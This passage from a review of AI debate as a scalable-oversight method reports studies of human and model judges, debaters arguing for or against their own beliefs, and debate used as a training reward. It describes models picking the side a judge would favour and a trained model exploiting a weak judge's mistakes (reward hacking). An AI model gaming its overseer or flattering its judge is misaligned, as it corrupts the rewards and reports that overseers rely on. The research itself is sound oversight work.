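| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 0.9 |

Among the models in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 84.4 percent to 76.6 percent with a consultant.

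A good model's verdict was informative mostly because of the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5.2's answers had a ratio of 5.6 before it read anything, and the debate raised this to 9.4. An overseer who only wanted answers to these questions would do far better to ask GPT-5.2 than to have a person read a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate added little because the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Models wouldn't have that prior knowledge of a new research result.

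The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false view of each technology. Debate barely moved Claude Sonnet 4 from an assigned view. Its accuracy went from 91 percent to 93 percent with the true view, and from 13 percent to 8 percent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy with the false view rose from 4 percent to 20 percent. These figures may partly measure how closely the models followed instructions, because they were told both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave good enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues had instead given models human-like personas, and those judges were more accurate than either people or models without personas.

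Panels of seven model judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 percent to 44 percent. In panels of identical models that were allowed to disagree, a judge in the minority was more likely to switch to the majority's answer when its own was right than when it was wrong (26 percent against 18 percent with three judges). Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it rose from 58 percent to 64 percent.

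### What the debater believes

In most of these experiments the researchers chose each debater's side, so one debater often had to argue against its own opinion. This could give the truth an advantage unrelated to the judge's skill. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, by some of the same researchers as the study of human judges, tested the effect of a debater's own opinions, using subjective questions such as moral dilemmas. Four models answered 300 questions five times each, and again after the researchers reworded them. The researchers kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same, and treated that answer as its belief.

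Models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared their arguments in pairs, it rated the ones that went against their beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. So a model's rating of an argument's quality isn't a reliable guide to whether the debater believes the argument.

Belief in this sense is only a stable answer, which can be wrong. Suppose the debater defending the model's belief wins 70 percent of debates. If the model is right about 90 percent of the questions, the true side wins 66 percent of the time, and the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the model is right about half of them, the true side wins half the time, and the verdict is no evidence about which side is right. If the model is right about only 40 percent, as it might be on a set of trick questions, the true side wins 46 percent of the time,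 and reversing the verdict would give the right answer slightly more often.

A debater that can choose its side may not argue for what it believes. In one study, researchers described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's answer, then asked the model which side it wanted to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like. Debaters in training may therefore learn to choose answers the judge will like instead of true ones when the judge's preferences are easy to guess. However, the study's questions had no right answers, and this strategy would be less rewarding with a judge who can check facts.

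### Using the verdict as a reward

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but for years most experiments tested only models that had already been trained. When the judge's verdict is used as a reward, debate should be evaluated by whether the trained system gives better answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates and found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the training. Training a consultant to be convincing produced no similar gain. The debate training didn't use the correct answers, so an overseer could in principle train models this way on questions she can't answer.

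In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied whether debate helps a weaker model give more accurate rewards. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic (the same model in another role) said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model, acting as judge, could see the whole problem. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its own solution without a critic. Neither role required the model to defend an answer it thought wrong, so consultancy was harder for debate to beat than a version in which the consultant has to lie half the time.

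The researchers averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that accepted everything would do badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is useful in training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model that bad reasoning is acceptable.

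In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had the critic's opinion, which it took on trust and summarized.

A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of replies added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and that the successful pairs were also the most capable ones. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

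*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, trained a model on a judge's verdicts. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right. In one condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

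Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. It reached 74.7 percent with a critic and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap from the lone judge's peak. The 2-point gain is small. The stability is probably more valuable, because a company without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training with a lone judge.

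Extra rounds helped in this study when the judge was weak enough. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, a critique gave better results than no critique, and letting the first model respond to the critic improved them further. With the normal judge, the first model's response made no difference.

In a separate test, the researchers trained critics using the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly, probably because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A more capable critic won't necessarily overcome this problem.

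The researchers list several limits. They scored only final answers, so a model could succeed with faulty reasoning. Debate took more training steps, and they don't fully understand why it kept the judge accurate. The judge and the model it assessed also had similar designs and training, which may not be true of a person overseeing a much more capable system. The most important open question is whether debate also helps with work that has no checkable answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from one that merely sounds good.

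### Why the results conflict

The information gap between debaters and judges explains much of the difference in results. Debate worked best where the debaters could quote a text the judge had never seen, and was least reliable where the judge could see the whole problem. Carro and colleagues' human judges fit this pattern, because they knew little about the technologies and could learn facts from the debaters, while the model judges already knew most of those facts.

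Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker. A much weaker judge can't follow the argument, and an equally strong one has little to learn from it. This would explain why debate made Gemma's judgments worse and GPT-5.2's better. But human judges presumably knew less about these subjects than any of the model judges, and debate still helped them. General ability may matter less than whether a judge can recognize a good objection.

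In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested debate on expert-level scientific questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, weaker judges picked the right answer 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as chance.

When the researchers instead told the models to find the source of their disagreement and let them change their answers, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time. The judge usually has less to do in this version, because the stronger models may settle the question themselves. But she has to trust the models, and Jiang and colleagues assume that both are trying to find the truth.

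The topic also affects what a critic can offer. A critic of a program can give an input that makes the code fail, and the judge can work through that one case, but a critic of a forecast about nuclear fusion may have nothing so decisive to show. Even when a decisive point exists, the debaters need enough skill to find it. GPT-4 often failed to do so in 2023, so its poor results are weak evidence about debates between current models.

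These explanations are hard to separate because the studies changed several things at once. The people in Michael and colleagues' study differed from GPT-4 in more than skill, and the best critics in Elasky and colleagues' study worked with the best judges. A clearer test would use the same questions and the same pair of debaters throughout, hide the source text from half of the judges, and include judges of several ability levels in both halves.

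Elasky and colleagues propose a check that an overseer could run now, before relying on debate. She would use tasks like her own whose answers she knows to measure whether the critic tells correct work from incorrect work better than the judge does. She would also read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.
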